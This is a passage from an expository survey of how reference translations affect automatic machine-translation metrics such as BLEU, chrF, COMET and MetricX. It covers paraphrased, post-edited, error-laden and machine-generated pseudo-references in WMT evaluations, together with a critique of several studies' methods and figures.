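The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy. The two teams got slightly different results with one reference, so the gains from adding references are more informative than the absolute accuracies.

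| Metric | Tang and colleagues: one reference | Tang and colleagues: with ten rewrites | Zeng and colleagues: one reference | Zeng and colleagues: generated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5% | 77.7% | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| chrF | 75.9% | 78.5% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| BLEURT | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| COMET | 82.8% | 83.9% | 83.6% | 85.4% |

BLEU gained about six percentage points in both studies, which is much more encouraging than the 2020 results. But BLEU with ten or more references remained well behind BLEURT and COMET with one. Those two neural metrics gained little from extra references.

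The elaborate instructions hardly mattered for ranking systems. When Tang and colleagues simply asked the model to paraphrase the sentence ten times, BLEU's accuracy reached 77.4%. The method of combining scores also made little difference to BLEU, which reached 78.5% with its built-in method and 77.0% with averaging. The flaw in combining references that Candidate 3 shows evidently did little damage here. For BLEURT and COMET, however, averaging lowered accuracy to 81.8%, below their accuracy with the human reference alone. The model's weaker rewrites probably drag the average down, whereas the maximum ignores them. With references written by people, *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) found that combining the scores for each sentence improved every metric it tested.

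Tang and colleagues also tried to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning. A second GPT-3.5 model classified 94.6% of the rewrites as acceptable, and discarding the others left BLEU's accuracy at 77.7%. When BLEU takes the maximum score across references, a bad reference does little harm unless a candidate resembles it. Ten rewrites that only changed the tense, which is normally an error, still raised BLEU's agreement with raters on single Chinese–English sentences from a tau of 0.145 to 0.168. All ten instructions together gave 0.194. As in Bawden and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the extra references mattered surprisingly little.

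Zeng and colleagues instead filtered for variety, keeping only the generated references that scored below 35 BLEU against the others for the same sentence. With a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces, accuracy was 74.1% with one human reference, 79.6% with all the generated references, and 81.3% with the filtered ones. On single sentences, the filter lowered agreement slightly in all three language pairs. The researchers call the threshold of 35 "an empirical number". If they chose it using the same data, the gain from filtering is probably somewhat exaggerated.

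### References that a system has already seen

Extra references can also help when a system has memorised the original one, since a language model's training data may include published test sets. Zeng and colleagues tested Japanese–Chinese translation with a model based on BLOOMZ, whose training data other researchers had found to include the test set. Against the original references, this model scored 34.5 on the same version of BLEU, while a strong specialised system scored 27.1. Against generated references, the specialised system scored higher, at 52.8 compared with 49.1 for the BLOOMZ model.

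To check the explanation, the researchers deliberately trained the specialised system on the test set. This raised its BLEU score by 8.8 points with the original reference but by only 0.3 with the generated ones. The generated references reduced the gain less for the neural metric BLEURT, from 2.5 points to 1.3. Memorising a translation teaches a system one particular wording, which raises its score less when BLEU accepts more wordings.

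However, generated references may favour the model that wrote them. GPT-3.5's translations scored 4.1 points below the specialised system's with the original reference, but only 0.4 below with references written by GPT-3.5. The original reference may have been unfair to GPT-3.5, whose English translations in another of the team's tests used a larger vocabulary than the human reference did. Or the new references may have raised GPT-3.5's score because they shared its habits, just as two human translators' references favoured literal systems in 2020. The Japanese–Chinese test had no human ratings that could settle this, and the 2022 WMT data can't either, because the competition took place before ChatGPT appeared and language models took over much translation work.

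## Translator skill, cost and errors in references

Adding inaccurate rewrites as extra references did little harm, because BLEU could still match the system's output against the original translation. A test set with one reference per sentence has no other translation to match against, so its organisers must decide how much to pay for a skilled translator.

Vilém Zouhar and Ondřej Bojar studied this choice in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*. They scored the output of WMT's 2020 English–Czech systems against four human translations: two from ordinary commercial vendors, one from a better vendor, and one by two translation scholars. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues, 2023) describes the scholars' procedure. One scholar drafted the translation, the other compared it with the English and commented on it,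 and they revised it until neither could suggest improvements. The data cover eight segments from each of 20 news articles, with about 31 words per segment.

The table gives the segment-level tau for each reference. Zouhar and Bojar compared pairs of translations of the same segment and counted only those whose WMT ratings differed by more than 25 points.

| Reference | BLEU | chrF | TER | COMET (2020) | COMET (2022) | BLEURT | Average |
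|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 0.082 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.159 | 0.129 |
| Vendor 2 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.092 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Better vendor | 0.109 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.154 |
| Scholars | 0.103 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.147 |

The differences are small. With the better vendor's translation, metrics picked the higher-rated candidate about 57.7% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for vendor 1. The choice of metric mattered far more, since either version of COMET with the worst reference beat BLEU with the best.

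Vendor 1's low figures may be due to how the reference was made rather than to poor translation. Zouhar and Bojar mention in a footnote that this reference is largely post-edited output from one of the systems in the test, which would give that system extra matches however good the translation was. Without vendor 1, the average ranges only from 0.141 to 0.154, and with 160 segments some of that variation is probably chance.

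The scholars produced the best and most expensive translation, but it was not the best reference. They often restructured sentences, partly to avoid translationese and partly because Czech uses word order to distinguish new information from what the reader already knows. For the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", one system's Czech output scored from 10 to 100 BLEU, depending on which of 13 good references was used. The score was lowest with the best human translation, which begins with Europe's elite and ends with the students. COMET, which compares meanings using a neural model, had the same problem. It gave the output 78 with that reference and at least 114 with any other.

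Correcting the references helped in most cases. Zouhar and colleagues had 11 annotators edit any segment they would not give the top mark. Professional translators' corrections raised the average tau by 0.025 for vendor 1 but by only 0.002 for the scholars' translation. More skilled editors did not always produce larger gains. Annotators without training improved all four references by 0.011 or more, while translation students hardly improved the two best ones and made the scholars' version slightly worse. All these corrections lowered the systems' scores, so a drop in BLEU after an edit does not mean the reference has become less useful.

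### Spending a fixed budget

An organiser with money to spare can pay for a better translation of each segment or for a second translation. Zouhar and Bojar treat this as an optimisation problem. If R<sub>l</sub> is the set of segments that vendor l translates, the task is to choose these sets so that the metric agrees with the raters as well as possible, while the total cost stays within a budget B:

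Σ<sub>l</sub> |R<sub>l</sub>| × cost(l) ≤ B

Every segment must have at least one reference. Otherwise the algorithm could shrink the test set, and small test sets can give high correlations by chance. The researchers set the cost per segment at 1 for the two ordinary vendors, 2 for the better vendor and 3 for the scholars.

Their algorithm first gives every segment to the cheapest vendor. Then, until the money runs out, it randomly either adds another reference to a segment or replaces a reference with one from a more useful vendor. Both moves favour vendors with high usefulness for their cost. The usefulness values (1, 2, 4 and 3) come from the correlations in the table above, so the algorithm has an advantage on these data that it would not have on a new test set.

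The researchers' results for different combinations show what each budget can buy. When a segment has several references, its score is the average of the metric's scores against each one.

| Cost per segment | References for every segment | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vendor 1 | 0.129 |
| 1 | Vendor 2 | 0.141 |
| 2 | Vendors 1 and 2 | 0.145 |
| 2 | Better vendor | 0.154 |
| 3 | Scholars | 0.147 |
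| 3 | Vendor 2 and better vendor | 0.166 |
| 5 | Better vendor and scholars | 0.159 |
| 7 | All four | 0.166 |

Suppose an organiser has 100 segments and a budget of 250 units. Having vendor 1 translate every segment costs 100 units. Switching them all to the better vendor costs another 100, and the remaining 50 pay for vendor 2 to translate half the segments. The expected tau is about 0.166 for that half and 0.154 for the other, an average of 0.160.

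This calculation assumes that results from different parts of the test set can be averaged, which Zouhar and Bojar found to be nearly true. When they took some references from a cheap vendor and the rest from an expensive one, tau was almost exactly the average of the two vendors' results, weighted by each vendor's share of the references. They had worried about mixing because the systems averaged 24 BLEU against vendor 1 and 37 against the better vendor. But their test compares two candidates for the same segment against the same reference, so the references for other segments cannot affect the comparison. Mixing is less safe for system-level BLEU, which pools its counts over the whole test set.

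With two or three times the cheapest budget, the algorithm got better results by upgrading some segments than by buying a second reference for all of them. At four times the cheapest budget, the best allocation used all four translations and gave some segments several references. When the researchers drew references at random from the original translations and their corrected versions, the gains levelled off at about seven references per segment. Taking the maximum over all four original translations slightly lowered tau for BLEURT and the 2020 version of COMET compared with using the better vendor alone, so averaging was safer.

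### Corrections that left the ranking alone

An earlier test suggested that reference quality hardly matters. In *The Impact of Reference Quality on Automatic MT Evaluation*, Hamon and Mostefa (2008) used material from TC-STAR, a European speech translation project. The material comprised 14 sets of about 25,000 words each in English–Spanish, Spanish–English and Chinese–English. Two agencies had translated every set, and professional translators checked 600 words of each translation. In the project's third year, for example, they gave 3 penalty points for an error in grammar or vocabulary, 1 for poor usage and half a point for punctuation or spelling. An agency had to correct any translation that got 40 points or more.

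Ten of the 14 sets needed at least one round of corrections, which reduced the average penalty from about 71 points to 23. The corrections changed the systems' average BLEU score by at most 2.2 points, and by less than a quarter of a point in more than half the cases. The ranking of the systems barely changed, with correlations of 0.96 to 1 between the rankings produced by the original and corrected references.

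Hamon and Mostefa did not compare these rankings with human ratings of the systems, but two nearly identical rankings must agree about equally well with any human ranking. A more serious limitation is that the agencies changed very little. In several sets they altered fewer than one word in a hundred, perhaps because the error reports covered only 600 of the 25,000 words. The systems were also much weaker than today's, and Hamon and Mostefa note that scores for poor output are less sensitive to changes in the reference.

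### Single sentences and whole systems

Zouhar and Bojar found an effect of reference quality on single segments, while Hamon and Mostefa found almost none on whole systems, where chance differences between sentences largely cancel out. The level of measurement may explain only part of this difference, because Zouhar and Bojar compared four separate translations, while Hamon and Mostefa compared one translation with its corrected version.

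The distinction also helps to reconcile the Czech results with those of Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), who found that a less accurate paraphrase gave better rankings. A restructured reference shares few n-grams with any candidate, which makes scores for single sentences noisy, but over a whole test set the metric still improves because it no longer rewards literal phrasing. If this is right, a free translation could be a poor reference for scoring single sentences but a good one for ranking whole systems. Zouhar and Bojar had too little data to test their references at the system level. They expect the scholars' translation to become more useful as language models produce less literal output.

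Kanojia and colleagues report that six of WMT26's language pairs have some form of human reference, chosen to help researchers study how reference quality affects automatic scores. A sufficiently bad reference also disrupts system rankings, so the level of measurement cannot explain all the conflicting results. BLEU did worse than guessing with the error-filled reference for the 2021 TED talks, and WMT had another bad reference in 2023.

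### A reference worse than most of the systems

In *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023) had raters mark errors in the references as well as in the systems' output. The English–German and Hebrew–English references had fewer errors than any machine translation. The Chinese–English reference averaged 4.83 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.10 for the best system, and ranked 12th of 16. On product manuals, its penalty was about four times that system's. The organisers first suspected the ratings, but they checked and confirmed that the reference contained many errors.

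The table compares system-level Pearson correlations for Chinese–English with those for English–German, which had a good reference. The last three metrics use only the source and the candidate.

| Metric | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.917 | 0.734 |
| BLEURT | 0.990 | 0.880 |
| COMET | 0.990 | 0.898 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.977 | 0.873 |
| MetricX-23-QE | 0.969 | 0.859 |
| CometKiwi | 0.946 | 0.963 |
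| GEMBA-MQM | 0.993 | 0.991 |

All four metrics that use the reference did worse on Chinese–English, while CometKiwi and GEMBA-MQM, which do not use it, did not. We would expect this if the reference caused the drop. But MetricX-23-QE, which also does not use the reference, fell by as much as MetricX-23, so something else about the texts or systems probably contributed.

To isolate the effect of the reference, Freitag and colleagues replaced the original human translation with a *synthetic reference*. For each of the 1,177 rated Chinese–English segments, they chose the translation with the lowest penalty from all the systems' outputs and the human translation, breaking ties at random. The synthetic reference had an average penalty of 0.66. GPT-4 supplied 314 of its segments, and the human translation supplied 209. The human translation was bad overall but still supplied many of the best segments,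 which suggests that its quality was uneven, although a single translator had done all the work.

With the synthetic reference, every reference-based metric agreed better with the raters at both levels. Part of this improvement came from the method itself, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the reference and to test the metrics. Much of the reference text also came from the systems being scored, so GPT-4's output was identical to the reference in at least 27% of segments. Even a useless metric that gave 1 point for a translation identical to the reference and 0 for anything else would probably rank GPT-4 first and Lan-BridgeMT second. The raters preferred the same two systems, but put Lan-BridgeMT first.

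The tie-breaking may have added another distortion. Yishu, the third-best system, supplied only 18 segments, while ANVITA, which came 14th, supplied 142. Random choices among equally good translations are unlikely to produce such a difference.

The English–German results suggest that this circularity does not explain the whole improvement. The researchers also built a synthetic reference for that pair, taking nearly half of its segments from machine systems, and its penalty was 0.87, against 2.96 for the human reference. Segment-level correlations hardly changed, while some system-level correlations rose and others fell. If matching a system's own output were enough to raise the correlations, they should have risen here too, though perhaps by less than for Chinese–English, where machines supplied 82% of the reference.

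A synthetic reference of this kind can help diagnose a problem but not avoid it, because building one requires expert ratings of every system, and those ratings already show which system is best. Freitag and colleagues also warn that it could favour new systems that resemble the ones it came from. They leave open whether a reference must be better than the systems it is used to score. The 2021 English–German data suggest that it need not be, because BLEU ranked the systems well with reference A, which had more errors than two of those systems.

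### How often references contain errors

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the error annotations for references in WMT's 2022, 2023 and 2024 competitions. In the first two years, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs, with Chinese–English in 2023 as the exception. In 2024, no human reference ranked first in any of the three pairs. The two English–German references came sixth and ninth of 19, the English–Spanish reference eighth of 15, and the Japanese–Chinese reference second of 15.

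In 2024, the gaps between the references and the best system were small: 0.43 penalty points for English–Spanish, 0.27 for English–German and 0.13 for Japanese–Chinese. These gaps show that references are no longer clearly better than the best systems, but they don't show that machines are now reliably better than professional translators.

Raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. These percentages depend as much on the raters as on the references. For English–Chinese in 2022, raters marked errors in 86% of segments, but the reference still ranked first. Three people rated each of those segments, instead of the usual one, and the percentages include minor complaints about style.

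Wrong names are rarer but more serious. They made up 3% to 15% of reference errors in the three language pairs where raters recorded them separately. Segments with a wrong name nearly always had only one. One Czech vendor translation turned Professor Blair Grubb, of an unnamed university, into a professor at "Blair Brubb University".

### Damaging references on purpose

To find out which errors mislead metrics, Kim and colleagues damaged good references in seven ways and scored the same candidates against both versions. They used 705 English segments with German, Chinese and Korean references that people had made by post-editing. The table gives the *violation rate*, the share of segments whose candidate scored higher against the damaged reference than against the clean one.

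| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Parts left in the source language | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Translation into a third language | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| A neighbouring sentence instead | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| A neighbouring sentence added | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Statement negated, or negation removed | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
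| Names replaced | 98% | 95% | 27% | 23% |

A low violation rate shows only a weak form of robustness. Using a reference in a third language lowered chrF by 40 points on average, and this counts as a success under that measure even though the candidate had not become any worse. The learned metrics XCOMET and MetricX-24 were less affected because they work across languages. This tolerance is not entirely a fault, since a correct Spanish translation contains useful information about whether a German one is right.

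The effect on rankings matters more. Kim and colleagues ranked nine systems (36 pairs) with clean and with damaged references. For five of the seven kinds of damage, at most two pairs changed order. This fits Hamon and Mostefa's finding that errors spread over a whole test set mostly don't change the ranking. It is still odd for chrF, which should have almost nothing useful to match when the reference is a different sentence.

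When references were in a third language, the learned metrics reordered three or four pairs and chrF reordered at most one. When names were replaced, chrF reordered six to eight pairs, and XCOMET and MetricX-24 reordered one to three. These changes are relative to the ranking with clean references, not to human ratings, so they measure instability rather than error. Real name errors should disturb rankings much less, because the test altered names in every segment it used, whereas WMT's raters typically found about 24 wrong names per 1,000 reference segments.

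### The 43-point gain from replaced names

Kim and colleagues report that replacing names in the reference raised a candidate's chrF score by 43.3 points on average, but changing names alone could hardly do this. If the candidate correctly has "Vicente Siso" and someone changes the reference to "Pablo Picasso", the candidate loses matching characters and the rest of the sentence stays the same, so the score should fall. It could rise only if the candidate had the name wrong and the replacement happened to resemble the mistake.

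According to the paper's appendix, a program finds the names and GPT-5.5 returns a list with one replacement for each, so the rest of the sentence should not change. The appendix's example does not fit this description. The English is "On a full charge, it gives me a runtime of about 4 hours", and the clean German reference means "When it is charged, I have a runtime of about 4 hours". Neither contains a name, but the version with replaced names means roughly "Weber charged it lasts about 4 hours", and the wording of the whole sentence has changed.

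This looks like an edit of a different German translation, which may have begun with "Voll aufgeladen" ("fully charged"). The program may have wrongly treated "Voll" as a surname. The examples of typing errors, an added sentence and reversed negation all start from the clean reference.

The size of the gain also suggests that the researchers started from a different text. The gain was 49.3 points for segments with the fewest replaced names, 43.3 for the middle group and 32.5 for those with the most. If the replacements themselves had raised the score, more of them should have raised it further. The gain would shrink this way if the researchers had replaced names in a text that was already much closer to the candidates, such as a machine translation, because each replacement would have removed some of the matches.

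If so, the violation rates for names mostly show that candidates score higher against text that resembles them. The same flaw would undermine the changes in ranking, the largest of which was 8 of 36 pairs, and the paper's claim that a single wrong name is the hardest to detect. Wrong names in references may still mislead metrics, but this experiment cannot show how much.

A mix-up of texts might also explain an odd result in another test. Kim and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3.5-27B to translate the English with either a clean or a damaged reference in its instructions. Replacing names in the reference moved the model's output 1.4 edits per 100 words further from the clean reference, while each of the other six kinds of damage moved it 23 to 25 edits further. The researchers conclude that the model ignores wrong names. But the other six kinds include both a few typing errors and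 an entirely different sentence, which should not affect a translation almost equally.

### References with natural errors

Kim and colleagues also looked at translators' own errors. The 2024 English–German data contain two human references, A and B. The researchers scored B as a candidate against A, keeping only the 288 segments in which raters had found no error in B. By their count, A was also free of errors in 73 of these segments and had errors in the other 215.

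B's average chrF score was 59.9 in the first group and 52.2 in the second. The correlation between chrF and the human ratings fell from 0.14 to −0.16. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that chrF starts to favour segments with a wrong reference. The correlation for MetricX-24 hardly changed, going from 0.26 to 0.24.

The correlations are hard to interpret because, if raters found no error in B, its penalty is zero in every segment, and a constant cannot correlate with anything. The figures must come from other ratings or translations, which the paper does not identify.

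The group sizes are also doubtful. Raters found errors in A in 47.6% of about 487 segments, or roughly 232. If 215 of those were among the 288 segments where B was correct, A would have errors in only about 17 of the other 199, where the English was presumably harder to translate. It would be more plausible if A had errors in 73 of the 288 segments and was correct in 215.

Even if the groups are right, errors in A may not have caused the drop in chrF. CometKiwi's score for B also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, although CometKiwi does not use the reference. The segments in the second group may have been harder, and two translators are more likely to choose different words for a difficult sentence even when neither makes a mistake.

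## References made from machine output

Correcting a machine translation, known as *post-editing*, is usually faster than translating from scratch. The translator changes only what is wrong, so the finished reference keeps most of the machine's words and nearly all of its sentence structure.

Both references in the church-bells example could have been made this way. An editor could get reference A by changing "have" to "face" in candidate 1, and reference B by changing "trouble" to "problems" in candidate 2. The table adds candidate 4, "the bells fell silent because the churches are in trouble", from a system built on the same base model as the one that produced candidate 1.

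| Candidate | BLEU, reference edited from candidate 1 | BLEU, reference edited from candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0 |
| 4, from a related system | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 66 |

Candidate 4 scores well against the first reference, though the editor never saw that candidate, because its system phrases sentences the way candidate 1's system does. This advantage goes to the same system in every sentence, so a larger test set doesn't cancel it out as it would chance resemblances.

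Some of the advantage is deserved, because good output needs few corrections and therefore stays close to the corrected text. But an equally good translation from an unrelated system scores lower, mostly because its wording differs from the reference.

### Correcting every system's output

One way to make this fair is to edit each system's output separately. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) proposed two measures based on edits. Translation Edit Rate (TER) is the number of edits that turn a candidate into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a run of words, counts as one edit. In *human-targeted* TER (HTER), an editor first corrects the candidate, and the corrected version serves as its reference.

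Candidate 1 needs one edit to become reference A, which has nine words, so its HTER is 11%. Candidate 2 needs one edit to become reference B, which has ten words, so its HTER is 10%. These similar scores seem right for two translations of about equal quality. Scored against reference A, however, candidate 2 would need at least six edits, for a TER of 67% or more. An organiser who post-edits one system's output and scores every system against the result in effect gives that system an HTER and the others an ordinary TER.

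Snover and colleagues found that HTER agreed with human judgments better than BLEU did, even when BLEU used the same human-targeted references. This may be because BLEU penalizes a wrong word differently depending on its position in the sentence, while HTER counts it as one edit anywhere. With four references, both TER and HTER agreed with a human judge at least as well as a second judge did.

HTER's weakness is that it needs a human editor again every time a developer changes the system. This makes it a form of human evaluation, even though a formula computes the score, so it can't replace a metric that scores a new version in seconds.

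### Post-editing in secret

For years, WMT told its translation agencies to translate from scratch, because references made by post-editing machine output would bias the evaluation. Agencies had a reason to ignore the rule, since post-editing saves them time.

Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, described two ways to detect post-edited references with BLEU. The first compares the system that the translator may have used with another good system. An unusually large lead for the suspected system suggests post-editing, but that system might simply be better. The second method therefore also scores both systems against additional references. If the lead is smaller against those, the system's quality cannot fully explain the original lead.

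Both methods suggested that the Czech reference in WMT's 2020 test set was post-edited machine output. A large difference between references does not prove post-editing, because two good translators can differ just as much, as WMT's 2021 English–German references showed. Kloudová and colleagues therefore read the Czech text and found traces of post-editing in particular sentences. They classified what they found, including errors the editor introduced and errors left over from the machine translation.

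This is probably the "vendor 1" translation in Zouhar and Bojar's later experiment. Researchers could apply the same test to the Croatian references that Popović compared, where Google's lead over Bing depended on the translator.

Hidden post-editing also undermines comparisons between people and machines. WMT's raters have often scored the reference alongside the systems' output. If the "human" translation is a corrected machine translation, the comparison is weak evidence of what a translator working alone would have produced.

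Post-editing does not bias a reference toward a system if a person wrote the first draft. For WMT24++ (2025), which extends WMT's 2024 test set to 55 languages and dialects, Deutsch and colleagues collected human translations and then had people post-edit them. The corrections in Zouhar's Czech experiments were also made to human translations.

### WMT drops the rule

WMT (2026) reversed its earlier policy by announcing that it would encourage translators to post-edit machine output and that many language pairs would have no human reference. WMT26 told metric developers that, unlike in previous years, references would come from post-editing or from automatic generation and selection. Czech–Ukrainian had no reference of any kind, and the organisers planned to analyse it separately because some metrics cannot work without one.

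In practice the change was less complete. The WMT26 test file labels each reference as human, post-edited or "pseudo" (machine-made), and the human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed include some translations made from scratch. The file doesn't record which system's output an editor started from. Metric developers would need this information to check whether that system or related systems had an advantage.

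The ratings do not suggest that post-editing a machine translation gives a better text than translating from scratch. When Kanojia and colleagues averaged scores over segments, translations from scratch came first and post-edited ones came eighth, behind six machine systems. When they averaged within each document first, post-editing rose to second. Raters marked fewer errors per segment in the post-edited translations than in those from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major ones (0.36 against 0.30). An editor might well polish the wording and overlook a mistake in meaning. The comparison is rough, however, because the two sets of translations do not cover the same segments.

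### References without a translator

Using uncorrected machine output as a reference is an older idea. Kanojia and colleagues trace it to Albrecht and Hwa, who in 2007 and 2008 compared candidates with the output of off-the-shelf translation systems. They trained a program on human ratings to predict quality from these comparisons, so it could learn how much weight to give similarity to each system's output, rather than assuming that output was correct. An ordinary metric has no such training and scores candidates as if the reference were correct.

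WMT26 needed references that any metric could use, but ten of its language pairs had no human references. Kanojia and colleagues, five of whom helped organise the evaluation task, built *pseudo-references* for these ten pairs and six others, covering 3,277 documents. Nearly two thirds were automatic transcripts of speech in videos, and the rest were mainly social media posts and news.

They first generated many translations of each document with seven models. Two of these, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are proprietary general-purpose models. The other five had downloadable weights, and two of those, TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5, were built only for translation. They ran most models with several prompts. The simplest was WMT's own instruction, and others added a request to analyse the source first, five sample translations, or a written description of the accompanying video or screenshot. The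 26 combinations of model and prompt produced about 80,000 translated documents.

The researchers then scored every translation with three reference-free metrics, which use only the source and the candidate. MetricX-24 predicts an error score from 0 to 25, where lower is better, while CometKiwi and xCOMET predict quality from 0 to 1. xCOMET also marks the words it classifies as errors. The first version of the selection program ranked the candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi and kept the one with the best average rank. It rejected any translation that damaged the HTML or JSON code in a structured document.

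### Fluent text in the wrong language

A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that the program had misidentified as Malay, which leaves 145 real failures. Failures were most common in languages for which models have little training data. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 documents were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian.

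None of the metrics measured whether a translation was in the requested language. A fluent Russian translation can convey the English source well, and perhaps better than a clumsy Kazakh one. For one document, a transcript of a phone call from an old film, a Russian translation by the model EuroLLM scored best on all three metrics, so reweighting them could not have stopped the program from choosing it.

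Kanojia and colleagues first tried two simpler remedies. The first kept whichever of the top three candidates most resembled the other two, which reduced the flagged documents from 154 to 87. It failed when several candidates were in the same wrong language, because they resembled each other. The second had GPT-5.5 post-edit every selected translation, with instructions to stay in the target language and change as little as possible. That left 19 flagged documents, 18 of them Indonesian, but GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the texts to fix an error that affected fewer than 5%.

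The solution was to penalise the wrong language during selection. For each candidate, the final program computes

F = (μ − m) / σ − 3p

where m is the candidate's MetricX error score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over all the candidates for the document. The last term applies only if the language identifier detects the wrong language, and p is its confidence, from 0 to 1.

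For the telephone conversation, μ was 8.42 and σ was 8.21. The Russian translation had an error score of 1.65, which gives (8.42 − 1.65)/8.21, or 0.82. The identifier identified the text as Russian with complete certainty, so the penalty lowered the result to −2.18. The program selected the best Kazakh translation, by Gemini, which had an error score of 2.58 and therefore an F of 0.71.

When candidates were nearly tied, the program chose the one with the fewest critical errors according to xCOMET. It also replaced 29 selections that had very poor MetricX scores with versions post-edited by GPT-5.5.

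The language identifier flagged none of the final selections, but it had also imposed the penalty, which weakens this result. The program also penalised some correct Indonesian translations because the identifier misclassified them as Malay. One person spot-checked the output in three of the 16 language pairs and examined translation quality in only one.

### Do pseudo-references rank systems correctly?

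Kanojia and colleagues tested the pseudo-references against WMT26's human ratings, which came out after the references were finished. They ranked the competing systems by chrF and compared this ranking with the raters'. For 1,363 segments, there was also a human translation made from scratch. On these segments, tau between the chrF and human rankings of 30 systems was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human references.

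Thirty systems form 435 pairs, and a little under 40 of these were ranked in the wrong order with either kind of reference. The difference of 0.01 amounts to about two pairs, which is too few to matter. The result is still remarkable for machine-made references, especially since raters scored them lower than the human translations of the same segments, at 78.0 against 83.7. As with the error-ridden reference A in 2021, lower translation quality did not make the references less useful for ranking systems.

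The test covers only one metric, though, and many pairs among its 30 systems are easy to rank. More importantly, it could only use language pairs that had human references, which excluded Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, where the candidates were poorest. Over all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, tau fell to 0.63. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the references, since raters judged different systems on different documents and chrF scores are not comparable between languages.

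The pseudo-references also ranked the wrong system first. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of them and also competed as a system. It got the highest chrF score against them, 64.0, but came only eighth in the human ratings. A developer choosing a system by these scores would have picked GPT-5.5, yet an error of this kind barely changes tau. Moving one system from eighth place to first reverses seven pairs, which lowers tau by about 0.03 in a field of 30.

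GPT-5.5's lead fits the church-bells example, where a system did best against a reference made from its own output. However, Kanojia and colleagues do not report how GPT-5.5 scored against the human references. If it came first there too, chrF itself would be partly responsible for the lead. They also calculated its eighth place themselves from the released ratings, which do not specify how to average the scores. The averaging method greatly affects where some entries rank. The pseudo-references, which WMT26 had rated as if they were a competing system, came 13th of 44 when the researchers averaged over segments and 20th when they averaged over documents.

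The same circularity arises when researchers assemble a reference from the best-rated system outputs, or have a language model paraphrase a human reference. The pseudo-references add a second kind of circularity, because they were selected with an automatic metric. A year earlier, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores may favour systems that use a metric to choose among several candidate translations. References selected with MetricX could also favour such systems, even when the scores come from a metric as simple as chrF.

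### A metric that chose the wrong translations

Kanojia and colleagues relied on MetricX because it ranked systems best of the three metrics when they compared them on WMT's 2025 human ratings, with a tau of 0.29 against 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. But choosing a reference means comparing translations of the same text, and even MetricX gave the better of two such translations the higher score only 58% of the time.

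The 2026 ratings show the downside of this. The table groups the selected references by the model that wrote them. The MetricX figures are averages over all of each model's translations of the rated documents, not just the selected ones.

| Model | Selected references rated | Average human rating | Average MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 564 | 54.1 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 578 | 79.0 | 5.06 |
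| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 506 | 80.9 | 5.11 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 377 | 52.8 | 5.40 |
| Tower-Plus | 122 | 63.9 | 9.51 |
| Aya-Expanse | 89 | 67.1 | 12.53 |
| EuroLLM | 35 | 62.6 | 13.03 |

TranslateGemma scored best on MetricX, but human raters scored its references about 25 points below those from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Document difficulty could explain some of this gap, since the models supplied references for different documents, but a comparison on identical segments rules it out as the main cause. The references the program chose from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about two points of the six strongest competing systems on the same segments, while those it chose from the open models scored 14 to 17 points below them. The six systems themselves scored about the same on both groups of segments.

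On speech, the references from open models were about 24 points behind. Raters judged these translations against the original video, while MetricX scored them against one line of the transcript at a time, including any speech recognition errors. A translation that faithfully reproduces a garbled line may therefore score well on MetricX but seem absurd to someone watching the video. Kanojia and colleagues do not test this explanation.

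For Armenian and Kazakh, the language penalty had the useful side effect of pushing the program towards GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which were more likely to write in the right language. The references for these two language pairs trailed the best systems by some of the smallest margins.

Kanojia and colleagues estimate very roughly that using only the two strongest models would have raised the average human rating of the references from 75.9 to 81.3. But it would also have made the evaluation more circular, because both models were also competitors and would have supplied all of the references instead of 44%.

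Recording where each reference came from, as Kanojia and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. Anyone comparing GPT-5.5 with another system can then leave out the documents whose references GPT-5.5 wrote. This removes GPT-5.5's direct advantage but not the kind candidate 4 had, because references written by another model may still resemble GPT-5.5's writing.

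## Whether learned and reference-free metrics escape the problem

Because chrF compares the candidate only with the reference, GPT-5.5 scored best against references it had partly written. A metric that also uses the source could give less weight to a faulty reference, and one that uses only the source and the candidate is unaffected by one. Both kinds exist, and some researchers argue that evaluation should no longer depend on references.

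### How learned metrics use a reference

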